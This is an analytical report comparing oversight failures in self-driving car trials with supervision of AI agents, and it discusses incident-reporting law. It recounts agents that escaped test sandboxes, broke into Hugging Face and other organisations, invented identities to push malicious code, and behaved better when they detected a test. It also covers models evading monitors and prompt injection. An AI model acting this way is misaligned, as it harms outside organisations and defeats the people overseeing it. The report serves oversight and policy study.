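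The release showed that remote drivers had been in control in two of the crashes, as Engadget noted. It took ten months for the public to learn this about the first, in which the car hit a metal fence. Until then, anyone counting Tesla's crashes would probably have blamed the driving software. Crashes under remote control need different remedies, such as better training for remote drivers or a lower speed limit when they are in control. Other narratives described minor events, including two clipped mirrors and a collision with a dog that ran into the street and survived.

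The release also helped Tesla by showing that other drivers had caused most of the 17 crashes. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some technical details from competitors, but they can do that by redacting a phrase or a version number. Disclosing that a remote driver had hit a fence would not help anyone copy Tesla's software.

### Who answered for the Tempe crash

Uber quickly settled with the victim's family. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Her office had taken the case because prosecutors in the county where the crash happened had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign. She decided this eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture. Those findings might not have changed her decision, because careless management is not necessarily a crime and many people at Uber shared in the harmful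 decisions.

Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the court could later reduce the felony to a misdemeanor.

Uber's operator didn't need to respond instantly, because an operator who was watching the road would have had a few seconds. A law journal article, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond that fast. It is more reasonable to ask whether Uber could expect her to be watching at that moment, after 73 trips around the same route.

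### The dispute over probable cause

Marc Green, a human factors specialist, calls it "nothing short of astonishing" that the NTSB named the operator's inattention, and not Uber's failures, as the probable cause. Green points out in *Death By Uber 4* that the board itself accepts both that people are bad at watching reliable machines and that Uber gave the operator that job. The NTSB has since written that people's limited attention makes them "poor monitors of automation."

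Green suspects that transport investigators use "probable cause" to mean the last event that somebody could have changed before an accident. This usage almost guarantees that they will name the person at the controls as the cause. Uber had months to find a safer way to run the trial, and the money and expertise to do it, while the operator had seconds to prevent the crash.

The best defense of the board is that she knowingly broke a rule. Trainers had covered the phone ban in her first week, and the NTSB notes that Arizona law also prohibits drivers from watching a video screen. Choosing to stream a show at work is different from looking away from an empty street, which complacency can explain.

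Green replies that it doesn't matter what she was looking at, because she looked away only after she had learned from experience that nothing would happen. He also mentions her claim that she was using Slack, a messaging app, for work. He goes too far in calling her behavior inevitable. If it were, every operator on that route would eventually have done something similar. Some may have, but Uber checked too few recordings for anyone to know how many.

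Green has the stronger case if the purpose of naming a cause is to prevent the next crash, which is the NTSB's stated mission. In each of its six recommendations, the board asked a company, a government or an association to change how it manages trials, rather than telling operators to pay more attention. The board's evidence would have supported naming Uber's weak supervision as part of the probable cause, alongside the operator's distraction.

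The same problem could easily arise with AI agents. If an agent deletes a customer database after asking for permission, the log will contain the name of the user who clicked "approve." Investigators who stopped there would miss how many prompts the user had already answered that day, whether this prompt explained what the command would do, and who decided that a tired person's approval was a sufficient safeguard.

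### Reporting duties for AI companies

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading Western developers have signed, sets specific deadlines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. The table compares these rules with NHTSA's order.

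| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Deaths and other serious harm; critical infrastructure failures; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No routine publication |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | An anonymous annual summary, starting in 2027 |
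| NHTSA's order | Crashes that meet set criteria | 5 days, or monthly for less serious crashes | Individual reports, sometimes with redactions |

New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour deadline when it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

California's definition is narrow. When an agent breaks into another company's computers but nobody gets hurt, as happened in 2026, the developer has to report it only if the agent deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The EU code fits such a case better because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline. However, the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company has put on the European market, so a developer could argue that they don't cover a model it uses only for research.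 California's law does cover internal use, and the state's reporting form must include a question about it.

A car company usually knows when it has had a crash, but an AI company has to notice that an agent did something harmful, then judge whether the model caused the harm and whether it was serious enough to report. A company that wants to avoid reporting can find room for doubt at each step. Neither the EU nor California requires companies to report a monitoring failure, such as a filter being off for months, unless it leads to a reportable incident.

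Regulators also have less power to stop an AI company than California had to stop Cruise. An AI developer needs no operating permit from California, so the state has no permit to suspend if a report turns out to be false. SB 53 does allow fines of up to $1 million per violation, and EU fines can be much larger because they depend on a company's worldwide revenue.

### What an independent investigator adds

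Under today's rules, a crash report on Tempe would include the time, the place, the car's speed and the pedestrian's death. A careful narrative might add that the operator was looking down. The report would not have to mention the one-second delay before emergency braking, the switch to one operator, or the recordings that nobody watched. The public knows about these because the NTSB had the authority to investigate and routinely published its evidence.

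The record on Cruise is weaker in this respect. Most of the detail comes from reports that Cruise paid for, and Exponent's report has long redactions. Cruise had already laid off much of its staff when the law firm Quinn Emanuel learned of two remote assistance workers who had apparently seen the crash. One declined an interview and the other never replied. San Francisco's transport agency asked the utilities commission for an independent investigation, but the commission relied on the law firm's report instead, according to SFist. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

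No country appears to have an equivalent of the NTSB for AI agents. When an agent causes harm, the public mostly depends on accounts from the developer or from evaluators the developer invited. An independent investigator would need the legal power to preserve logs and interview staff before they leave. It would also need to publish enough evidence for others to check its conclusions.

The NTSB took twenty months to finish its Tempe report, and an AI company might replace its model several times in that period, so speed is a reasonable objection to investigating AI agents the same way. But the NTSB also publishes preliminary reports, as it did on the Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin, and the organizational failures it finds usually last longer than any version of the software. Investigators could withhold evidence that would be dangerous to publish, such as instructions for getting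 an agent past its safeguards, and still publish who was supposed to be watching the agent, what they saw and when they acted.

Getting people to speak candidly to investigators is harder. Federal law keeps NTSB reports out of civil lawsuits, which gives companies one less reason to hide their mistakes, but it didn't protect the Tempe operator from criminal charges. An engineer who ignored an alert about an AI agent may hesitate to talk to investigators if prosecutors could bring charges. Lawmakers who set up an investigator for AI would have to decide how far to protect such people, and whether to protect someone who knowingly broke a rule.

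## When AI agents left their test environments

In just over two weeks in summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or companies during cybersecurity tests. Outside researchers reported a milder case involving a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Developers run such tests to learn how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. They usually switch off some of the protections in the version customers use, because those would hide what the model can do. They rely instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that serves the same purpose as a closed track for a test car. If an agent in the sandbox can reach the internet, the test becomes a real-world trial without the staff such a trial needs.

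### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most tests, apart from one another. The agents got past both limits, worked together, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

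The technical report that OpenAI (2026) published alongside that account shows how many warnings came first.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | No effective escalation |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
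| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

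The agents were back on the internet by July 8, one day after testing resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI took eleven days to notice that its agents were online again.

By June 27 the people on call knew that agents were leaving one another messages. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. A tool had raised the alarm in June, and people investigated it but let the test continue. A critic's claim in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that OpenAI did no monitoring is therefore too harsh.

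OpenAI had not used its automated monitors, which check agents' reasoning, on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

The choice of problems made the incident worse. The set of 898 included 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents kept looking for a way to complete tasks when they should have given up. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

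It also paused some training, isolated its test environments more strictly, and began requiring automated monitoring of tests in which its more capable models can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule requires staff to justify continuing, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop the test. NASA shifted the burden of proof in the opposite direction before the Columbia disaster.

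### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations.

In the tests, a model had to find a piece of hidden information on another computer. Irregular, an outside testing company, provided the environments. Anthropic had told the models in writing that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. The false statement made the models more dangerous because it led them to treat real computers as part of the exercise. One older model continued its attack even after recognizing that the target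 was real, while the newest model stopped, but only after it had broken in.

Nobody was watching the logs live, and the earliest of these cases, from April, went unnoticed for about three months. The two organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs. It has since promised to expand its monitoring of test transcripts and check outside testers more rigorously.

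Testing the connection before the first run would have been much easier than finding the problem in the transcripts. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so someone picking transcripts at random would have to read about 15,000 for an even chance of finding one.

The July review also missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing files for METR. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known cases again but no others as severe, according to SecurityWeek. This is encouraging, although a search that misses half of such cases would still find all four about 1 time in 16.

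### Meta and Moonshot

Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. The Information had reported the story earlier that day, according to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access.

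That statement identifies the limit that failed but leaves out who was watching, how long the break-in went unnoticed, who discovered it and what Meta changed. Two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) raised concerns in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's real-time detection and how the company authorizes tests with reduced safeguards.

Anthropic and Meta used the same testing company, so their cases may come from one mistake. This makes the two cases weaker evidence of a general problem than two unrelated failures would be, but they show that an error by one contractor can expose several developers at once.

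Frontier Security, an American research company, tested Moonshot's model Kimi K3 independently of Moonshot, using free software from the UK's AI Security Institute, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. During the test, the model went online and looked for answers on a public code-sharing site, but did not break into anything. Frontier acknowledged that its own network settings were part of the problem, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

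Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. The case is therefore no evidence of how Moonshot supervises its tests, and nobody has reported how long the open connection went unnoticed or what changed afterward. Frontier considers the case more worrying than the American ones because anyone can download Kimi K3 (The Next Web, 2026). The concern about misuse is fair, since Moonshot can't watch or stop a copy running on somebody else's computers, but looking up an answer online is much less serious than attacking a company.

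### Ten of 122 runs

The British case has the clearest numbers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test that went wrong, not a study designed to measure misbehavior. The institute was using seven models to compare a new simulated computer network with an older one. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

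Agents took 19 unauthorized actions in those ten runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized action | Share |
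|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. In some runs, AISI's instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. That error can't be the whole explanation, since some agents with correct instructions also went out of bounds.

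The activity began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and shut the test down within an hour. The team relied on general network monitoring because AISI had nothing designed to track the test in real time. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough." OpenAI's disclosure had been public for four days when the activity began. It was a good reason to pause any test with open internet access, although four days was little time to change course and OpenAI's case involved an escape from a closed environment.

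AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

On September 26, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These incidents include much more than break-ins. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes them as episodes in which models behaved unexpectedly. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, notes that most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

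The total in the Axios report depends on what counts as an incident. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts and ended with four confirmed break-ins, and someone could call either number a count of incidents. Without a fixed definition and the number of runs searched, readers can't use the total to tell how often agents misbehave or whether their behavior is getting worse.

The backlog is better evidence of how the companies review their records. Some of these episodes may have sat in unread logs, and others may be behavior that staff had seen before and not thought worth reporting, but the total doesn't show how many were of each kind. The second explanation would be closer to NASA's acceptance of damaged seals.

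### Comparison with the vehicle record

The table compares each case with four patterns from the vehicle trials. "Shown" means the tester's or developer's own account establishes the pattern. "Plausible" means the known facts fit the pattern, but an important fact is missing. "Not supported" means there is no good evidence for the pattern. For Meta and Frontier Security, this is partly because they have published little.

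| Case | Safeguard absent or wrongly configured | Too few people watching | Unread records | Late reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shown | Plausible | Shown | Shown within the company |
| Anthropic | Shown | Shown | Shown | Not supported |
| Meta | Shown | Plausible | Not supported | Plausible |
| Kimi K3, tested by Frontier Security | Shown | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |
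| AISI | Shown | Shown | Plausible | Not supported |

The first pattern appears in all of these cases, but in different forms. OpenAI and AISI chose to test without certain protections, much as Uber chose to disable Volvo's emergency braking. Anthropic and Meta believed that a limit was in place when it was not. Such a mistaken belief is in one way more dangerous, because a team that knows a safeguard is off can try to compensate. The missing protections mattered. In a test OpenAI designed after the incident, adding the instructions and software controls that ChatGPT customers get reduced its models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

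None of these accounts describes a staffing cut like Uber's move from two people per car to one. The Anthropic and AISI accounts show only that nobody was following the runs live. Cybersecurity experts were surprised that AI companies couldn't see such behavior in real time, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). At OpenAI, people did see warning signs, so adding watchers without clearer authority to stop the test might have made little difference.

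The unread records most closely resemble Uber's video. One OpenAI agent wrote that its attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized," and no person or automated monitor read this in time. Anthropic had kept the transcripts of its agents' break-ins for months. AISI's staff began reading their records within minutes of the alert, but the institute is now checking past tests for similar behavior it may have missed.

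The testers told the public fairly quickly once they understood what had happened. OpenAI took one day and Anthropic took six. AISI took a week, going by the publication date in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. Meta has not established when it learned of its case, so its delay could have been anything from hours to months.

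The warning from late May did not reach the people inside OpenAI who needed it. In its initial disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and did not mention the earlier warnings. It published them five weeks later. Cruise had also left out an important fact, but OpenAI labeled its first findings preliminary and corrected the omission itself.

### Misconfiguration and drift

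Anthropic and Meta attribute their cases to a misconfigured test environment. OpenAI mainly blames previously unknown software flaws, and AISI left the connection open on purpose, so misconfiguration doesn't explain every case.

Where misconfiguration does apply, it doesn't rule out organizational drift. A misconfiguration is a fault in a system at a particular time, and drift is one way such a fault can arise or survive. It would be drift if Irregular's environments had been closed at first, someone had opened the connection to get one test working, and later tests had inherited the setting. It would also be drift if developers had once checked the connection themselves and gradually come to trust the contractor. It would not be drift if the connection had been open from the first day and nobody had ever checked it, because the safeguard would have been missing all along.

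Anthropic has had this last kind of fault elsewhere. A setting disabled its filters for dangerous biological content in contractor chats from the filters' introduction in May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web. The fault was present from the start, so it did not result from decay, and it lasted eleven months because no check caught it.

The open internet connection could have been missed because checks became less careful over time or because they were never careful enough. The break-ins span several months and involve four models, so the problem persisted through more than one round of testing. Anthropic accepts that checking every connection in advance and reviewing logs more thoroughly could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely. Its July account doesn't establish whether it or Irregular had ever been more careful about either. Drift is plausible here, and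 Meta has published too little to judge whether it happened there.

AISI provides the best evidence of drift because it admits that it relied on an old judgment for too long. Its practice stayed the same while the models became more capable, which made the practice less safe. In Rasmussen's terms, the safety boundary moved toward the organization, and each decision to run another test in the usual way looked reasonable.

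Much as Vaughan found at NASA, staff at OpenAI saw something abnormal, fixed the part they understood, and carried on. But this lasted only about six weeks, and nobody outside the company knows why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. Drift is plausible in this case too, but it has not been shown, since they may only have misjudged one alert.

A few records would go a long way toward settling the question.

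| Record | Evidence of drift | Evidence against drift |
|---|---|---|
| Dated history of network settings | Someone opened a closed connection, and later tests kept the setting | The connection was open from the first test |
| Log of connection checks | Checks became rarer or stopped | Nobody ever made them, or they continued as before |
| Reasons for continuing after a warning | Staff pointed to earlier warnings that had led to no harm | Staff misunderstood that particular warning |
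| Approvals for tests with reduced safeguards | Testers reused an old approval for stronger models | Testers reassessed the risk for each model |

Only AISI has published an answer to any of these questions, in its admission about the old risk judgment. OpenAI has given the dates of its warnings but not the reasons for the decisions, and is still reviewing how its staff responded. METR is reviewing Anthropic's transcripts, which can show what the models did but probably not who approved a network setting two years ago. Irregular has promised a white paper, which could answer the question for both Anthropic and Meta if it includes a dated history of the settings.

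### The European investigations

A regulator could demand these records. According to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after deciding that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

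On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine could reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

The law may not cover these cases. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. That argument looks stronger against OpenAI, which restarted its tests after several warnings, than against Anthropic, which did not know that its test environments were open. The Commission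 would have to show that Anthropic should have checked.

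## Where the comparison between cars and AI agents holds and fails

Several AI safety papers cite the Tempe crash to warn against assuming that a machine is safe because a person is watching it. The warning is sound, but AI agents differ from test cars in ways that make some supervision problems easier and others much harder.

### What AI researchers took from Tempe

Raji and Dobbe ask whether the Tempe crash was a case of "absent supervision," a phrase from a 2017 set of test problems for AI agents, which they take to mean that a developer has no plan for a driver who isn't in a position to react. They say Uber did have a plan, its video checks, but neglected it. They compare the crash with one in 2016 near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden Autopilot but had come to rely on it.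 They conclude that in both cases the failure lay in how people used the safeguard, not in how it functioned technically.

That is only partly true of Tempe, because technical safeguards were missing too. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and limited emergency braking in its own software. Raji and Dobbe also use the phrase too loosely. The 2017 problem was about whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is away. Uber's car drove the same way whether or not the operator was watching, but an AI agent might behave differently.

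Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, use the crash to discuss who is responsible for what an agent does. They start from what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Neither the developer nor the user fully controls an autonomous system, and blaming the machine makes little sense, so nobody seems responsible for the harm. They reply that such a system acts together with the people who design and supervise it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, an adult who sends a child with a gun to rob a bank is responsible for the robbery, even though the child does most of the work.

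They fault Uber for failing to prevent complacency, leaving the operator confused about her role and equipment, and largely ignoring warnings from staff. The operator believed that an automatic braking system was on. She also said she had been told to follow a work channel on Slack while driving, which Uber denied. They warn that developers of AI agents may try to avoid liability by having users approve a plan at the last second. In their view, an approval counts only if the user had the time and information to judge the plan.

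That warning is useful, but their account of the crash relies on a magazine article and an ethical analysis, and it contains errors. They write that the NTSB found Volvo's system would likely have prevented the crash, but the board said only that it might have. They also cite the alert 0.2 seconds before impact as a reason to doubt that the operator could have stopped in time, although an operator watching the road would have had a few seconds.

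Their general argument is also incomplete. They suggest that a Tesla owner who agrees to supervise the car can be accountable for a crash, while Google is accountable if it does the supervising itself. By that rule, the Tempe operator was accountable, because supervising was her job. They avoid this conclusion by adding that she may not have had enough support. Most of the argument then depends on how much support is enough, which they don't specify.

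In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) use the term "liability sink" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a machine's errors. They propose mapping everyone's duties before a system goes into use, then looking for duties that are unassigned, assigned to two people, or never communicated. In Tempe, such a map could have shown that nobody took over the second crew member's job of watching the road. It would have helped less with the unwatched video, because Uber could have assigned the task to a supervisor who then didn't do it.

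### Time to intervene and chances to undo

The time available to stop an agent ranges from milliseconds to days. A command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone has read it, while people have two days to check on an agent that spends a weekend rewriting a program.

More time to intervene helps only if someone uses it. David Rein of METR cites the OpenAI run that staff took two and a half hours to stop after a person began looking (Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*). Nearly nine-tenths of the total delay came after that point. The slow step was deciding what to do and carrying it out, whereas in a car it is noticing the hazard. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 900 actions in two and a half hours.

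Stopping a car suddenly in traffic can cause a crash, which was one reason Uber limited automatic braking in its test cars. A company can usually pause an AI agent without hurting anyone. But suddenly stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database might leave some records in the old system and some in the new one.

People can also undo many of an agent's actions, for example by restoring an earlier version of a file, but they can't take back a leaked password or a payment that a thief has spent. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, describe a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose private data without any action by the user.

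Qi and colleagues also note that a small early error can grow as an agent continues. Suppose an agent reads the date 03/04 as March 4 when the company means April 3, and changes the due dates on 10,000 invoices. For the first hour, the company can undo the mistake by restoring the old file. A week later, staff have paid some invoices and added new ones, so restoring the file would erase their work.

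### Harm that nobody notices

People usually notice when a car hits something. Some of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents went unnoticed for months, even by organizations whose systems the agents had entered. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a car.

The rule of three can take this into account. Suppose a serious error occurs in a share r of sessions, and somebody notices a share d of those errors. The chance of getting through n sessions without a noticed error is:

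(1 − rd)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rdn)

If a company would notice only a fraction d of serious errors and knows of none in n sessions, the 95 percent upper bound on the true error rate r is 3/(dn) instead of 3/n. For 10,000 sessions with no known serious error, the bound is 1 in 3,333 if the company would have noticed every error, and 1 in 667 if it would have noticed only one in five.

The company therefore has to estimate d. AISI did this for an automated monitor that looks for cheating in its tests. It ran the monitor on cases of cheating that people had already identified. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, which is sensible because those cases were probably easier to detect than the rest. In AISI's starkest example, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. An attempt that set off no alert might never have been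 counted.

### Many copies and many tasks

Cars can share a fault, as Waymo's recall of 3,067 vehicles showed, but agents can run in far greater numbers. Suppose a fault appears once in every 100,000 hours of operation. If Uber's 40 cars in Tempe had each driven ten hours a day, the fault would have appeared about once every eight months. Among the 30,000 agents that Anthropic had working at any one time in August 2026, it would appear about seven times a day. The developer could find and fix such a rare fault within days if somebody noticed it.

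Agents can also fail together. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to flash crashes, sudden price collapses in markets dominated by high-speed automated trading. Cars that share a road rarely affect one another this strongly. If thousands of agents responded badly to the same software update, they could easily overwhelm a review team large enough for an average day.

The Tempe operator drove the same 11.2-mile route repeatedly, whereas someone supervising an agent might check a database query in the morning and a travel booking in the afternoon. The variety may make complacency less likely, but it also requires more knowledge, because far fewer people can spot a wrong line in a payroll calculation than can recognize a person in the road.

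The variety of an agent's tasks also makes its past success less informative. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an agent is trustworthy only for particular tasks and particular users. If an agent completes 3,000 sessions without a serious error, the upper bound on its overall rate of serious errors is 0.1 percent. But if those sessions were split evenly among 30 kinds of task, the bound for each kind is 3 percent, because it was tested in only 100 sessions. A company that extends an agent from programming to payroll should therefore give little weight to the agent's programming record.

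### Employees and customers

Uber could film and dismiss its operators because they were employees. The driver monitoring Tesla's system in the Williston case was a customer, whom Tesla could not discipline, although it could have changed the car. The NTSB found that Tesla's use of the steering wheel to check whether drivers were engaged was ineffective, and that the driver did not understand the system's limits.

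AI companies rely on both groups. A company can't film the customers who answer its approval prompts, but its software can record how long each prompt stays on the screen. If people approve most long commands in under a second, they aren't reading them. The company could then ask people to do something small before approving the riskiest actions, such as typing the name of the folder the agent is about to delete.

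Customers have their own files to protect, but that does less for outsiders, who are in the position of the pedestrian in Tempe.

### Agents that recognize a test

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. This is the closest vehicle example of a machine that behaves differently under observation, but AI models can learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it.

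Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. For example, the blogger peralice (2026) reports a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs of one task, but in 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The blogger calls the work very tentative, and it tested only one task and one added sentence.

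OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate substantially in the other direction. The effect of stating a purpose may explain part of the blogger's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

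Chinese models went from almost no ability to recognize tests to nearly the level of US models in a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. This ability also makes improvements in behavior hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than the one that took the most serious actions in AISI's summer incident. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized that they were being evaluated.

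The danger in a staged rollout is that an AI agent will behave worse once supervision is relaxed, whereas removing the operator from a test car weakens a safeguard without making the car drive worse. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent oversteps its instructions in 1 of every 1,000 sessions while it is watched, and a monitor catches 80 percent of these cases, leaving 0.2 uncaught per 1,000 sessions. A manager who removes the monitor would expect 1 uncaught case per 1,000, five times as many as before. If the agent oversteps five times as often when unwatched, the true figure is 5 per 1,000, or 25 times as many as before.

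One remedy is to compare tests with records of ordinary work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to provoke bad behavior. But records of ordinary work are harder to grade than tests because nobody knows in advance which sessions contain a failure.

### Reasoning that monitors can't read

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. By that definition, Uber's car was easy to monitor after the fact, because it kept a detailed log that the software could not distort in its own favor.

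AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that agents' written reasoning is becoming less useful to monitors. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving things out of it when told to. They also more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions during simulated escapes from weak sandboxes. AISI had instructed the models to try these things, so the results show what models can do, not how often they do it unprompted. Taylor and colleagues write that some of the decline came faster than they expected. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when written reasoning is the main clue.

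According to Rein, agents still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehavior, and the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. But he advises companies to protect the systems that record and display this evidence as carefully as any other security system. An agent with broad access to a company's computers might be able to alter its own record. The company can guard against this by sending logs to a separate system that the agent can't change.

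### When the monitor is also a model

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that automated monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. These monitors read far faster than people and don't get bored. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, their catch rate did not fall as a session went on.

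An AI monitor may share blind spots with the agent it watches. Two models trained on similar data could both classify an outdated security setting as safe. Qi and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email contains instructions that an agent mistakes for its user's. A monitor that reads the same text could make the same mistake. In Tempe, by contrast, Volvo's separate emergency braking did not share the fault in Uber's software.

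A calculation with invented numbers shows the cost. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 1 of every 100 sessions, and its monitor misses 10 percent of errors. One session in 1,000 then contains an uncaught error. Now suppose that half of the agent's errors come from a mistaken belief that the monitor shares. The monitor misses all of those and 10 percent of the others:

1/100 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0055

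That leaves 5.5 uncaught errors per 1,000 sessions instead of 1. A test with planted errors might not reveal the problem, because the monitor might still catch 90 percent of errors written by people. A better test compares the developer's monitor with one built on another company's model, using real errors that customers or engineers discovered later. If the second monitor catches many errors that the first one missed, the developer should use both.

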